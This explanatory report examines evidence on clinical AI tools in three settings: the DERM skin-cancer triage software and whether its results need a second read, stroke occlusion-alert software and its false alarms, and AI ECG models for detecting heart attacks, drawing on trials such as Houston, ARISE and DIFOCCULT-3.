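Skin Analytics argued that the committee had weighed the software's risks but not the harm patients already suffer from long waits. It also argued that ordinary remote dermatology could not solve the shortage, because a dermatologist still has to read every picture. NHS England agreed, and wrote that only automated AI could reduce the work of first assessments. A clinician at a trust that had offered remote dermatology for seven years reported that the trust still could not keep up and had more than 4,000 patients on its routine list.

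In its replies, NICE accepted that the need was real and pointed to the passage in the guidance that describes it. It conceded less on accuracy, repeating that nobody had shown DERM to be equivalent to a dermatologist and citing an estimate that if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, a second read would raise it to about 98%. It also asked for more evidence on whether DERM would free up more of dermatologists' time than a well-run remote service would.

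Another commenter called further research unnecessary, costly and potentially unethical because it would delay an effective technology. A research team at the University of Birmingham said more evidence was needed, particularly on darker skin, but that for many uses hospitals could continue gathering it after they started using the software. The final guidance follows that approach.

Lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried about software discharging patients on its own. In a survey of consultants in Leicestershire, only 17% agreed that no dermatologist needed to review lesions that DERM had classified as benign, although Walton and colleagues could not tell how many consultants had been asked. Staff at the four evaluation sites found the second read reassuring, and some opposed removing it at this stage. In the evaluation's economic model, however,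 health was slightly better and costs were lower without the second read at every site, though the model had little data on what happens to patients with missed cancers.

### The exception for black and brown skin

Both NICE and NHS England want the second read to continue for patients with black or brown skin. NHS England applies this to the whole three-year period, including at hospitals that have otherwise moved to autonomous use. The stated reason is a lack of data. NHS England says DERM has performed similarly in these patients so far, but that they make up few of the cases and skin cancer is rarer among them.

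Thomas and colleagues had confirmed outcomes for only 94 lesions on Fitzpatrick types V and VI, the two darkest skin types on the scale. Only one was a cancer, and DERM flagged it. That result is compatible with a true sensitivity of anything from 3% to 100%. To show with reasonable confidence that sensitivity is above 95%, DERM would have to flag 59 such cancers without missing any. Stakeholders told NICE that Black and Asian patients account for fewer than one in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses, so a study would need roughly 12,000 skin cancers to include 59 from these patients, compared with the 1,150 that Thomas and colleagues had.

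DERM cleared only 44% of the benign lesions among the same 94, compared with about 65% expected from its results for all patients, after allowing for which version assessed each lesion. The lesions themselves may have been different, but patients with darker skin may well get more false alarms. A second read of benign results would not prevent these.

For patients whom DERM clears, the exception offers some protection at little risk. The second reader can send them to hospital but cannot clear anyone DERM has flagged, and the read takes no more than two days. But if second readers are as cautious with patients DERM clears as with others, about four in ten of those patients will stay on the urgent pathway, nearly all of them without cancer. The exception will therefore delay reassurance far more than treatment, and some patients will have an unnecessary biopsy.

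It is less clear how much protection the second read gives. The company told NICE that clinicians are also less accurate when they assess skin lesions in Black and Asian patients. If so, the dermatologist may miss the same cancers that the software does, and the second read would be least useful to the patients for whom NICE kept it.

The rule also works only if someone records the patient's skin type. In Birmingham, staff had not recorded it for 63% of the lesions assessed by the older version and 35% of those assessed by the newer one. The company's platform can automatically send cleared patients with skin types V and VI to a clinician, which the company says affects 2% to 4% of patients. Walton and colleagues also count type IV as darker skin. In Thomas and colleagues' data, lesions on type IV skin outnumbered those on types V and VI by about three to one. Under the company's rule, cleared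 patients with type IV skin would go home without a second read. NICE's experts advised that studies should measure skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on the Fitzpatrick scale.

### When a hospital is ready to stop

NHS England advises hospitals new to DERM to consider starting with a second read for every patient, and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It does not set a number of cases or a rate of missed cancers for making that move. Skin Analytics describes the starting period as a time for staff to learn to take good pictures and recognise unsuitable lesions.

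Those are sensible things to test, because some of DERM's errors start before the software analyses a picture. In Thomas and colleagues' study, the older version classified three rare cancers as benign. Two were melanomas growing beneath normal-looking skin, and the panel decided that staff should not have photographed them for DERM.

But a starting period is too short to measure reliably how many cancers the software misses. A trust with 10,000 referrals would do about 875 second reads in three months. At the four-site rate, dermatologists would find about three cancers in those reads, and any number from none to six would be unsurprising. A hospital that found none could not tell whether DERM was performing better there than elsewhere or the result was due to chance.

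A later check would answer that question better. A dermatologist could read a random tenth of benign results after the patients had gone home, and the hospital could recall anyone whose lesion looked suspicious. This would cost such a trust about £6,000 a year. One trust would find only about one cancer a year this way, but the company has 25 NHS partners. If each were that size and they pooled their results, they would find nearly 30 a year, enough to show within a year or two whether the software was getting worse.

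## Stroke: alerts sent before the radiologist has read the scan

When a clot blocks a main artery of the brain, the patient's chance of living independently falls with every hour before a doctor removes the clot, whereas a two-day wait for a second read does little harm to a patient with a suspicious mole. To save time, many stroke centres use software that analyses the scan within minutes and alerts the whole team, who start preparing for treatment while doctors review the images.

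### What an hour of delay costs

Most strokes are ischaemic, meaning a clot has cut off the blood supply to part of the brain. In about 30% of these, according to *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*, the clot is in one of the large arteries (a large vessel occlusion). In a thrombectomy, a specialist punctures an artery, usually in the groin, threads a catheter up to the brain and pulls the clot out.

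*Time to Treatment With Endovascular Thrombectomy and Outcomes From Ischemic Stroke* (Saver, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) pooled five randomised trials with 1,287 patients. When the specialist punctured the artery three hours after symptoms began, thrombectomy left about 39 more patients in every 100 with less disability than drug treatment alone. The figure was 30 at six hours and 16 at eight hours, by which time the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Among patients in whom thrombectomy restored most of the blood flow, about 5 fewer in every 100 were independent three months later for each hour of delay (95% confidence interval 2 to 8). A more recent meta-analysis, *Success with incrementally faster times to endovascular therapy (SWIFT-EVT)*, found a similar effect, with the odds of independence 22% to 25% higher for each hour saved.

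The estimated loss from delay is greater when time is measured from hospital arrival. In a passage quoted by MDedge, Saver and colleagues estimate that for every 15 minutes saved between arrival and restored blood flow, 25 more patients in every 1,000 would be independent. That is 10 in every 100 per hour, twice the other figure. Part of the difference may be because hospitals record arrival to the minute, while the time a stroke began is often a guess. By these two estimates, saving one minute for each of 1,000 patients would leave one or two more of them independent.

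### How the alert reaches the team

Doctors look for the blocked artery on a CT angiogram, a CT scan that uses injected dye to show the blood vessels. In a serial workflow, each person waits for the one before. A radiologist reads the angiogram and tells the neurologist, who calls the specialist, who asks for the procedure room.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, describe software used in parallel with the radiologist's reading at four hospitals in the Houston area. The scanner automatically sent each angiogram to a program called Viz.AI. Transmission and analysis together took less than five minutes on average. If the program detected an occlusion, it sent an alert to the clinical team's phones. The team could view the images and message each other about the patient in the same app. The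 alert often arrived before the angiogram was available on the hospital's viewing system.

The phone images are good enough to start preparations, but they do not replace the radiologist's reading. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same product as notification-only, and its phone images as compressed and not meant for diagnosis.

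### The Houston trial

The four hospitals switched on the alerts one at a time between January 2021 and February 2022. In this design, called a stepped wedge, every hospital starts without the software and ends with it. The hospitals still waiting show whether treatment is getting faster even without the software. The order was random, except that the main academic hospital went last because its many trainees needed more time to prepare.

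The trial included 243 patients who arrived through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy, 140 before the alerts were introduced and 103 after. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 to 88 minutes. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Most of the time saved was between the start of the CT scan and the start of the procedure. The time until patients received a clot-dissolving drug hardly changed.

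That main analysis did not adjust for the date, although the researchers had warned that gradual improvement can distort before-and-after comparisons. Adjusting for it left the estimate at 11.3 minutes but widened the interval to 0.5 to 22.1 minutes. The trial is therefore good evidence that the alerts saved time, but weaker evidence of how much time they saved.

At 90 days, 42% of patients treated after the switch were independent, compared with 32% before it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 had a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0. That interval is about twice as wide as expected for 243 patients, so the researchers probably knew the 90-day outcome for only some of them. Even with complete outcomes, the trial was far too small to detect the likely benefit. Saver and colleagues' estimates imply that treating patients 11 minutes sooner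 would leave one or two more in every 100 independent. Reliably detecting a gain of one in 100 would take roughly 35,000 patients in each group.

Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. The difference is statistically significant but hard to credit to the software, because Saver and colleagues found no clear change in mortality even with an hour's delay. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not fully explain the fall, but they point out that fewer patients in the later group had a blocked internal carotid artery (13%, compared with 21%), where a clot is particularly dangerous.

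The analysis covered only patients who had a thrombectomy. It left out anyone whose arteries were open when an alert brought the team in, and anyone whose occlusion was missed entirely. The trial therefore measured the benefit of preparing early for patients who needed it, but it cannot show the consequences of false alarms.

### How much depended on the messaging

The trial introduced the alerts, phone images and messaging together, and staff knew that their coworkers could now see how quickly they responded. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that being observed may have made teams faster.

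*Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms* (Ebirim, Le and Samaha, 2026) examined app use and treatment times for 101 of the patients. Each additional comment per patient was associated with a 2.6-minute shorter time from arrival to the procedure (confidence interval 0.1 to 5.1). The number of users per patient made no detectable difference. At 2.6 minutes per comment, about four more comments per patient would go with a reduction as large as the trial's average.

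Having the app on more phones does not seem to help unless people use it to message each other. But the comparison involves only four hospitals, and how much staff wrote was not randomised, so teams that write more messages may simply be better organised. The hospital with the most comments per patient, 5.8, was the academic one, which differed from the others in many ways.

In Akhter and colleagues' study of 222 patients at a hospital in the Miami area, the median time from arrival to puncture fell from 109 to 75 minutes after the hospital began using the software. Just over half of that gain came after the angiogram had been read, when a faster diagnosis could no longer help, which fits the idea that coordination matters as much as detection. The study compared two periods at one hospital, and one author works for the software's maker, so the 34-minute gain is less trustworthy than the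 11-minute gain in Houston.

### Transfers between hospitals

Patients often arrive first at a hospital that does not perform thrombectomies and then need an ambulance to one that does, which puts more time at stake. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports on 26 English hospitals that introduced stroke imaging software. At those without a full stroke service, patients who needed a transfer left 64 minutes sooner when doctors used the software. By the estimate of 5 in 100 per hour, saving that much time would leave about five or six more of every 100 successfully treated patients independent.

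The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy at the 26 hospitals also doubled, from 2.3% to 4.6%. But the rate rose at hospitals without the software too, from 1.6% to 2.6% (Wilkinson, 2025, *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients*). If the 26 hospitals would otherwise have improved at the same pace, the software accounts for about one extra thrombectomy per 100 stroke patients.

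NHS England also reports that patients whose scans the software had analysed were more likely to have a good outcome at discharge. The study was observational, and doctors may have used the software more for patients they already thought they could treat, who would have done better anyway.

*CATalyze-AI* (2026), a Catalan study, found less benefit. Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues compared 129 patients transferred from two local hospitals before the software was introduced with 136 transferred afterwards. In both periods, neurologists at the main centre assessed the patients remotely and made the decision. The median time from arrival to the ambulance request was 59 minutes before and 61 minutes after.

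Patients nevertheless reached the procedure about 31 minutes sooner. The local hospitals had started doing CT angiograms for 81% of patients instead of 28%, so the main centre had to repeat fewer scans. Any hospital could do more CT angiograms without software. Disability at 90 days was the same in both groups, though the study could not have detected the effect of treating thrombectomy patients half an hour sooner.

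### Four false alarms for two occlusions

One hospital tried an occlusion detector in its emergency department for most of September 2021 and then removed it. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48 patients had a CT angiogram in that time and two had a large vessel occlusion. The software flagged both, so its sensitivity was 100%. Its specificity was 92%, about what the manufacturer had promised.

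Two of the 48 patients at the hospital had an occlusion, and the software flagged both. It also sent false alerts for 8% of the other 46, or about four patients. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was therefore 2 out of 6, or 33%. The manufacturer had reported 95% to 98%, but between 45% and 62% of the patients in its test data had an occlusion, compared with 4% at the hospital. If half of the 48 patients had had an occlusion, the same software would have sent 24 true alerts and about two false ones.

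The radiologists concluded that the tool was inaccurate, which is understandable because four of its six alerts were wrong. The software was right about 44 of 48 patients, but for 42 of them it was right by sending no alert, which people rarely notice. Scaringi and colleagues recommend showing radiologists performance figures that assume occlusions are about as common as they are among their own patients. A hospital that had expected two in three alerts to be wrong might have kept the software, especially since four false alarms in 27 days is only about one a week.

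The share of alerts that are false depends on how common occlusions are among the patients a hospital scans. In *Impact of pre-test probability on AI-LVO detection*, Olivé-Gadea, Mayol and colleagues (2025) reviewed 80 studies and used the published accuracy of eight commercial products to estimate this share. Among patients whom stroke specialists already strongly suspected of having an occlusion, 84% had one, and at most one alert in 43 would be false. Among all patients with a suspected stroke, 14% to 19% had one, and between one in six and just over half of alerts would be false.

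Specificity can matter even more. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested a newer product, which also looks for clots in medium-sized arteries, across ten hospitals in 2024.

| | Scans | With an occlusion | True alerts | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, 2021 | 48 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
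| Ten hospitals, 2024 | 2,804 | 224 | 178 | 11 | 94% |

Occlusions were about twice as common in the second study, but that explains only a small part of the difference in positive predictive value. Twice as many occlusions at the first hospital would have raised its value to about 52%, at a specificity of 92%. The newer product's specificity of 99.6% would have raised it to about 91% with the same patients. The first hospital's figures are also very imprecise because they come from only 48 patients.

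Other software still produces many false alarms. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* reports false notifications in up to 20% to 30% of cases in routine use, often because the patient moved or an artery was narrowed but not blocked. It warns of alert fatigue, in which staff who see many false alarms respond more slowly to real ones. The review also notes that few studies have shown any improvement in patients' outcomes at 90 days.

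### Occlusions that trigger no alert

If a team relies on alerts, a patient whose occlusion the software misses may wait longer than before. The 2026 review cites a sensitivity of 69.2% for clots in the second segment of the middle cerebral artery, a smaller branch, compared with more than 87% in the first. *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* describes 11 occlusions that a program would have missed on its own, all suitable for thrombectomy. Eight were in that second segment, which many programs are not designed to check. Software also sometimes gives no result, as it did for 227 of the 3,031 scans that Andersson and colleagues collected.

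Radiologists miss occlusions too. In the ten hospitals, the software and the radiologists each found about 81%. In 42 scans, the software found occlusions that the radiologists had missed, and the radiologists had reported or at least suspected the roughly 40 that the software missed. Hospitals would therefore find many more occlusions by using both than by using either alone.

The software and the radiologists seem to make completely different mistakes partly because of the study's method. Experts reread only the scans that the software or the radiologist had flagged as positive or doubtful. If both missed a clot, nobody looked again, so the true sensitivity of each is lower than 81%, and some of their mistakes overlap. The 42 scans also don't show how often a radiologist would have dismissed a correct alert, because the study compared the software's findings with the radiologists' reports.

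A parallel check can catch both false alerts and missed occlusions as long as a radiologist promptly reads every angiogram, including those without an alert. If a department reads flagged scans first, a patient whose occlusion the AI missed has to wait until those are done. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* recommends carefully re-evaluating negative results.

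### Which steps can start on an unconfirmed alert

Staff can safely start any step that they can cancel without harming the patient. Akhter and colleagues mention getting the procedure room ready and having the specialist available sooner. But puncturing an artery can cause bleeding or damage the vessel, and staff can't undo it if the scan turns out to be normal.

| Step | Cost if the alert is false | Start before a doctor confirms? |
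|---|---|---|
| Calling the team | Interrupted work or sleep | Yes |
| Preparing the procedure room | Staff time, and a room briefly unavailable | Yes, unless another patient needs it |
| Requesting an ambulance for transfer | An ambulance briefly tied up | Yes, if staff can cancel it |
| Driving the patient to another hospital | A needless journey, and less time for other care | No |
| Anaesthetic and arterial puncture | Possible injury to a patient who needed no procedure | No |

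Waiting for a doctor to confirm the alert before starting thrombectomy need not delay treatment. In Houston, alerts arrived within minutes of the scan, but the median time from the start of the scan to the start of the procedure was still 72 minutes. A doctor who reads the angiogram promptly will therefore finish long before the room and the team are ready. Even at a hospital where 94% of alerts are right, skipping the reading would save no time and would expose patients with false alerts, the other 6%, to a needless procedure. The doctor also has to decide whether thrombectomy would help, since a blocked artery alone is not enough to justify it. In the Catalan study, the software rated some transferred patients as likely to have an occlusion based on a plain CT scan, and only 66% of them had the procedure.

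Preparation could begin even earlier. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* proposes an alert based on the plain scan done before the angiogram. A clot sometimes shows up on the plain scan as a bright spot, but human readers see this sign in only 40% to 65% of occlusions. The alert would prompt staff to prepare the room, and doctors would still use the angiogram to decide whether the patient needs it.

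When most alerts are false, even harmless preparation burdens the stroke team. Suppose each true alert leads to a thrombectomy that starts 11 minutes sooner. At the hospital with two false alarms for every true one, the team would respond to between 100 and 200 false alarms for each additional patient who ended up independent. At the ten hospitals' rate, it would respond to between three and six. Many stroke teams would accept even the higher number, but it is a lot to ask of people called in from home at night. A hospital with that many false alarms could send the first alert only to the doctor on duty, who would glance at the images and call the others if the alert looked real. That would take a minute or two and spare the rest of the team most of the needless calls.

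## Heart attack: acting on an AI reading of the electrocardiogram

A heart attack usually starts when a clot blocks one of the arteries that supply the heart muscle. As with stroke, a specialist team has to gather before anyone can open the artery, so an early alert could save time. Hospitals have tried software that alerts doctors to heart attacks, and researchers have tested whether such software can detect mistakes in call-outs doctors have already made.

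### The electrocardiogram and the catheter team

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG takes ten seconds and produces 12 traces, or leads, each showing the heart from a different angle. Guidelines recommend that emergency departments record and read an ECG within ten minutes for patients with chest pain. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* points out that this rule constantly interrupts emergency doctors, although only a small fraction of these patients have a blocked artery.

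Doctors look mainly at the ST segment, the short stretch of the trace after the main spike of each heartbeat. A blocked artery often raises it above its normal level. *Time for a Diagnostic Paradigm Shift From STEMI/NSTEMI to OMI/NOMI (DIFOCCULT-3)*, a Turkish trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, gives the standard cutoffs. The segment must rise by at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads, except in two of the chest leads, where the cutoff is 1.5 mm for women, 2 mm for men aged 40 or over and 2.5 mm for younger men. A heart attack with this pattern is called an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) and triggers emergency treatment.

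A doctor who sees the pattern calls out the catheter team. *The appropriateness of single page of activation of the cardiac catheterization laboratory* describes a hospital in Seoul where an emergency physician sent a single page, which texted the patient's name, age, sex and arrival time to the on-call cardiologists and laboratory staff. The team threads a catheter through an artery to the heart and takes X-rays of the coronary arteries (an angiogram). If one is blocked, they open it with a small balloon. The Seoul hospital aimed to do this within 90 minutes of the patient's arrival.

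Each half hour of delay raises mortality over the next year by 7.5%, according to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*. Reading the ECG takes up little of that time. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Alarm Strategy Facilitates Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction*, the median time from the ECG to the call-out fell from six minutes to four after the hospital introduced an AI alarm. If the effect of delay is proportional, even saving all six minutes would lower mortality by only about 1.5%, or 0.15 percentage points for a patient with a 10% risk of dying.

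Patients lose far more time when a doctor reads the ECG and sees no emergency. If a heart attack shows no ST elevation, hospitals usually stabilise the patient first and do the angiogram later. But *The Irreversible March of Time* reports that 25% to 33% of these patients turn out to have a completely blocked artery. While they wait, damage spreads outwards from the inner layer of the heart muscle.

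### The ARISE trial in Taipei

ARISE is the largest randomised trial of an ECG alert for STEMI with results on treatment times and deaths. It ran at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei from May 2022 to April 2023 and included 43,234 patients who had an ECG in the emergency department or on a ward. In the intervention group, software read the ECG and alerted clinicians to a suspected STEMI, but doctors still made the diagnosis and decided on treatment. The control group had usual care. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* lists Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council as the funder and records no financial interests among the researchers.

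Only 145 patients, about one in 300, had a STEMI with a blocked artery on the angiogram (77 in the intervention group and 68 in the control group). Among those who came through the emergency department, the median time from arrival to opening the artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without.

The alerts seem to have helped most where patients would otherwise have waited longest. A quarter of the control patients waited more than 137 minutes, while a quarter of the intervention group waited 90 minutes or more. If doctors normally need only a few minutes to read an ECG and call the team, most of the gain probably came from heart attacks that they would otherwise have recognised late. For emergency and ward patients together, the median time from the ECG to opening the artery fell by less, from 83.6 to 78.0 minutes.

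The trial compared treatment times only in patients whom doctors had diagnosed with STEMI. An alert can change who gets that diagnosis, so the two groups may be less comparable than randomisation would otherwise make them. The trial also took place at a single hospital, and the staff knew when they had received an alert.

The results on deaths are harder to interpret:

| Deaths | With alerts | Usual care | Odds ratio |
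|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac | 85 | 116 | 0.73 (p = 0.029) |
| All causes | 1,153 | 1,127 | 1.02 (p = 0.568) |

There were 31 fewer cardiac deaths with the alerts, but 57 more deaths from other causes. Faster treatment cannot explain a difference of 31. By the estimate of 7.5% per half hour, treating patients 14 minutes sooner would lower mortality by about 3.5%. If one in ten of the 77 patients with STEMI would otherwise have died within a year, this would prevent about a quarter of one death. The alerts may also have found a few heart attacks that doctors would have missed, but the intervention group had only nine more confirmed cases than the control group. Chance or differences in how doctors recorded the cause of death are more likely explanations. New heart failure was also no less common with the alerts (340 cases, compared with 304).

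The software's positive predictive value was 89.5%, but calling out the team on every flag without waiting for a doctor would save a few minutes at most. Having a doctor check the ECG while the team is being called out, as with the stroke alerts, could save the same minutes. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* summarises the trial's first results. Patients in the alert group reached the catheter laboratory an average of 43 minutes after the ECG, compared with 52 minutes in the control group. Even 43 minutes leaves a doctor ample time to stop a call-out that looks wrong.

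### The Busan comparison

A Korean study found a smaller gain at a hospital that was already much faster. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, compared 761 patients who came to a Busan emergency department on days when staff could see the software's reading with 763 who came on alternate days when staff could not. The reading appeared on the treating team's screen within seconds. The attending physician remained responsible for every decision, including whether to call the catheter team.

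The mean time from arrival to opening the artery was 40.0 minutes on AI days and 47.3 minutes on other days. Most of the difference was in patients with unusual symptoms such as dizziness or stomach pain. Their mean time to the start of the procedure was 42.3 minutes on AI days and 57.1 minutes on other days. For patients with chest pain or breathlessness, the difference was about three minutes and could be due to chance. Doctors are more likely to be unsure about a patient without chest pain, so it makes sense that a prompt would help with these patients. About 17% of patients died in hospital in each group.

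The study was not randomised, and the groups differed in ways that alternating days should have evened out. Women made up 63% of patients on ordinary days and 48% on AI days, and more patients on AI days were in the most urgent category. Some of the published figures also conflict. In both symptom groups on AI days, the mean time to opening the artery was shorter than the mean time to starting the procedure, which is impossible if both means cover the same patients. The paper also lists 439 patients as having the procedure on AI days but only 398 as admitted to the hospital. Like ARISE, the study found that AI saved time, but its estimate of how much is not reliable.

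Choi and colleagues also compared the software with doctors on 118 ECGs from the days when doctors could not see its reading. A panel of experts judged that 60 showed STEMI. The software identified 58 of these and the doctors identified 41. The software gave 14 false alarms and the doctors gave nine. The experts saw only the ECG, so these figures measure agreement with the panel, not whether an artery was blocked.

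### A model that checks the doctors

Many call-outs are unnecessary. The software could also look for these by rechecking ECGs that doctors have already acted on. Several studies have tested a model called Queen of Hearts for this. Its maker, Powerful Medical, trained it to recognise blocked arteries confirmed by angiogram, whether or not the ECG meets the ST-elevation criteria.

The largest of these studies used a registry of 1,032 call-outs at three American centres between 2020 and 2024. Angiograms and blood tests confirmed a heart attack in 601 patients, and the other 431 call-outs were false alarms. The model read the ECGs afterwards, so it did not affect care. The lead author was Powerful Medical's chief medical officer, according to the company's *PMcardio Reports Positive RCT Results and Late-Breaking Clinical Science for STEMI Detection* (2025).

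The model recognised 553 of the 601 heart attacks on the first ECG (92%), while standard triage recognised 427 (71%). The company reports that the false-positive rate fell from 41.8% to 7.9%. But the American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* gives the model's specificity as 81%, which means it wrongly flagged 19% of the 431 false call-outs, or about 82. The two figures agree if the 7.9% is a share of all 1,032 call-outs. If it were a share of the 431, the specificity would be 92%.

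Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, did a similar study of 304 call-outs at a Houston hospital. Powerful Medical ran the ECGs through the model without seeing the patients' results. The model correctly classified 86 of the 118 false call-outs as false (72.9%) and flagged 166 of the 186 true heart attacks (a sensitivity of 89.2%).

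If the Houston hospital had cancelled the call-out whenever the model's answer was negative, it would have avoided 86 needless call-outs but also cancelled 20 for patients with a true heart attack. Nearly one in five of the model's 106 negative answers was wrong. In the registry, the same rule would have cancelled about 349 false call-outs and 48 for true heart attacks.

The break-even formula counts the harm of a wrongful dismissal separately, as L. Cancelling a call-out on a negative answer would be worthwhile only if a wrongful dismissal did less than about four times the harm of a needless call-out on the Houston figures, or about seven times on the registry's. A needless call-out exposes the patient to the small risks of an angiogram and takes up the team's time, whereas a patient whom the hospital wrongly turns away may permanently lose heart muscle or die. Most doctors would surely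 say that a wrongful dismissal does well over seven times the harm. Some of the false call-outs were also useful. In Houston, 18 of those 118 patients had a narrowed artery opened and 12 had bypass surgery, although they did not meet the definition of a sudden blockage.

Cooper and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the model can help doctors decide but should not be a stand-alone test. A negative result could instead prompt a cardiologist to look at the ECG again while the team is on its way. That second look would matter more for some patients than others, because the model recognised 15 of 17 false call-outs due to thickened heart muscle but only 9 of 16 in patients whose hearts had stopped and been restarted.

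### Patients for whom nobody called the team

Every patient in these two studies had an ECG or symptoms worrying enough for someone to call the team. The data therefore leave out the heart attacks that doctors overlooked, which probably had the least obvious ECGs. As a result, sensitivity is likely to look higher than it would among everyone with chest pain. The studies also cannot show whether the model finds more heart attacks than doctors do overall because, as Cooper and colleagues explain, nobody can measure the sensitivity of ordinary care using only patients for whom someone called the team.

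*Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence* tested the same model on 24,511 patients who came to Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Of these, 467 had a blocked artery.

| Patients studied | Share with a confirmed heart attack | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-outs, American registry | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Call-outs, Houston | 61% | 89% | 73% |
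| All with chest pain, Sweden | 1.9% | 52% | 99% |

The model missed nearly half of the blocked arteries in Sweden, but the standard ST-elevation criteria missed 77%. The model would probably miss a smaller share among chest pain patients in general, because the study left out people whom ambulances took straight to a coronary care unit, including many of the clearest cases. Specificity is higher in Sweden because most people with chest pain have an ECG that looks nothing like a heart attack, while a false call-out usually involves an ECG that a doctor has already misread.

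The positive predictive value in Sweden was 51%, compared with 89.5% in ARISE. The two studies used different software and different definitions of a heart attack, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is better. As with the stroke alerts, a hospital has to measure the positive predictive value on its own patients.

Timothy Henry, who presented the registry results, said that researchers still need to test the model in actual use. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* makes the same point, describing the registry's gains as modelled rather than observed. A study of old ECGs cannot measure whether doctors who see the model's answer would ignore it or defer to it too readily.

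### Call-outs that clinicians cancelled

Cardiologists already act as a second check on emergency doctors, since they can cancel a call-out they think is wrong. In Houston they cancelled only five of the 304 call-outs, and a later angiogram confirmed a heart attack in one of those five patients.

Powerful Medical's *Can an AI ECG algorithm improve diagnostic accuracy for acute coronary occlusion* (2026) reports a larger study of such cancellations. The researchers reviewed 1,224 call-outs from three referral centres over 17 months. Clinicians had cancelled 185 of them because they judged that the ECG did not meet the ST-elevation criteria. Seventeen of those patients had a blocked artery. When the researchers applied the criteria again, eight of the 17 ECGs did meet them.

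These cancellations stopped 168 false call-outs and 17 true ones, or about ten false for every true one. The model's negative readings would have stopped about four false call-outs for each true one in Houston and about seven in the registry. The clinicians' better ratio may be partly due to their study's stricter definition of a heart attack, which counted only arteries with little or no blood flow. Cooper and colleagues also counted arteries with reduced flow. Patients who had no angiogram after the cancellation could not be counted as missed blockages, so there may have been more than 17.

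Of these 185 cancellations, 17 (9%) were wrong. This figure is different from *m* in the break-even formula, which is the share of all true heart attacks that the check dismissed. Calculating *m* would require dividing the 17 by every true heart attack among the 1,224 call-outs, including those where the team went ahead, but the study left those patients out. If 60% of the other 1,039 call-outs were for true heart attacks, roughly as in the registry and in Houston, there would have been about 640 true heart attacks in total, and clinicians would have dismissed fewer than 3% of them. With 40%, the figure would be about 4%.

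Even a small *m* matters when a dismissal can be fatal. Among the cancelled call-outs, the model flagged 16 of the 17 patients with a blocked artery, but its specificity was 73.2%, so it also flagged about 45 of the 168 patients without one. If a hospital cancelled a call-out only when the clinician judged it false and the model did not flag the patient, the rule would have prevented 16 wrongful dismissals in this study. It would also have led to about 45 needless call-outs, or roughly three for each dismissal prevented, while still stopping 123 false call-outs.

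That rule looks better than letting either one cancel alone, because the model caught nearly all of the clinicians' mistakes. But with only 17 cases, the model's true sensitivity in such patients could be as low as about 71%. The result also depends on clinicians reaching their own view before they see the model's answer. Otherwise, automation bias could lead them to miss the same heart attacks the model misses.

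### What DIFOCCULT-3 is designed to settle

None of these studies shows whether patients do better when doctors treat every suspected blockage as an emergency, including those without ST elevation. DIFOCCULT-3, the Turkish trial, tests this at 18 centres. Each centre divides its interventional cardiologists into two teams, and a patient's treatment depends on which team is on duty. One team follows the ST-elevation criteria, while the other looks for any sign of a blocked artery and, if it finds one, opens the artery at once.

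When the second team is on duty, the paramedics, referring doctors and emergency staff who see the patient first can photograph the ECG with a phone app that runs the Powerful Medical model. The app shows either "OMI" (occlusion myocardial infarction, a heart attack from a blocked artery) or "Not-OMI". If it shows OMI, they tell the interventional cardiologist, who makes the final decision. The app is disabled when the other team is on duty.

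The main outcome is death or readmission to hospital for any cause within one year. The researchers calculated that about 6,000 patients would be enough to detect a 13% reduction, but they may not find one. Earlier trials of clot-dissolving drugs suggested that patients with ST elevation gain more from urgent treatment than others do, and the current criteria are based on that finding. However, those trials grouped patients by their ECG, and many people without ST elevation had no blocked artery to open.

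Powerful Medical reported early results in October 2025. Among patients with a blocked artery but no typical ST elevation, the new approach shortened the time from the ECG to opening the artery by nearly five hours. That is about 20 times the saving in ARISE, which suggests that recognising overlooked heart attacks could matter much more than treating obvious ones faster. The company also reported better blood flow after treatment and better movement of the heart wall.

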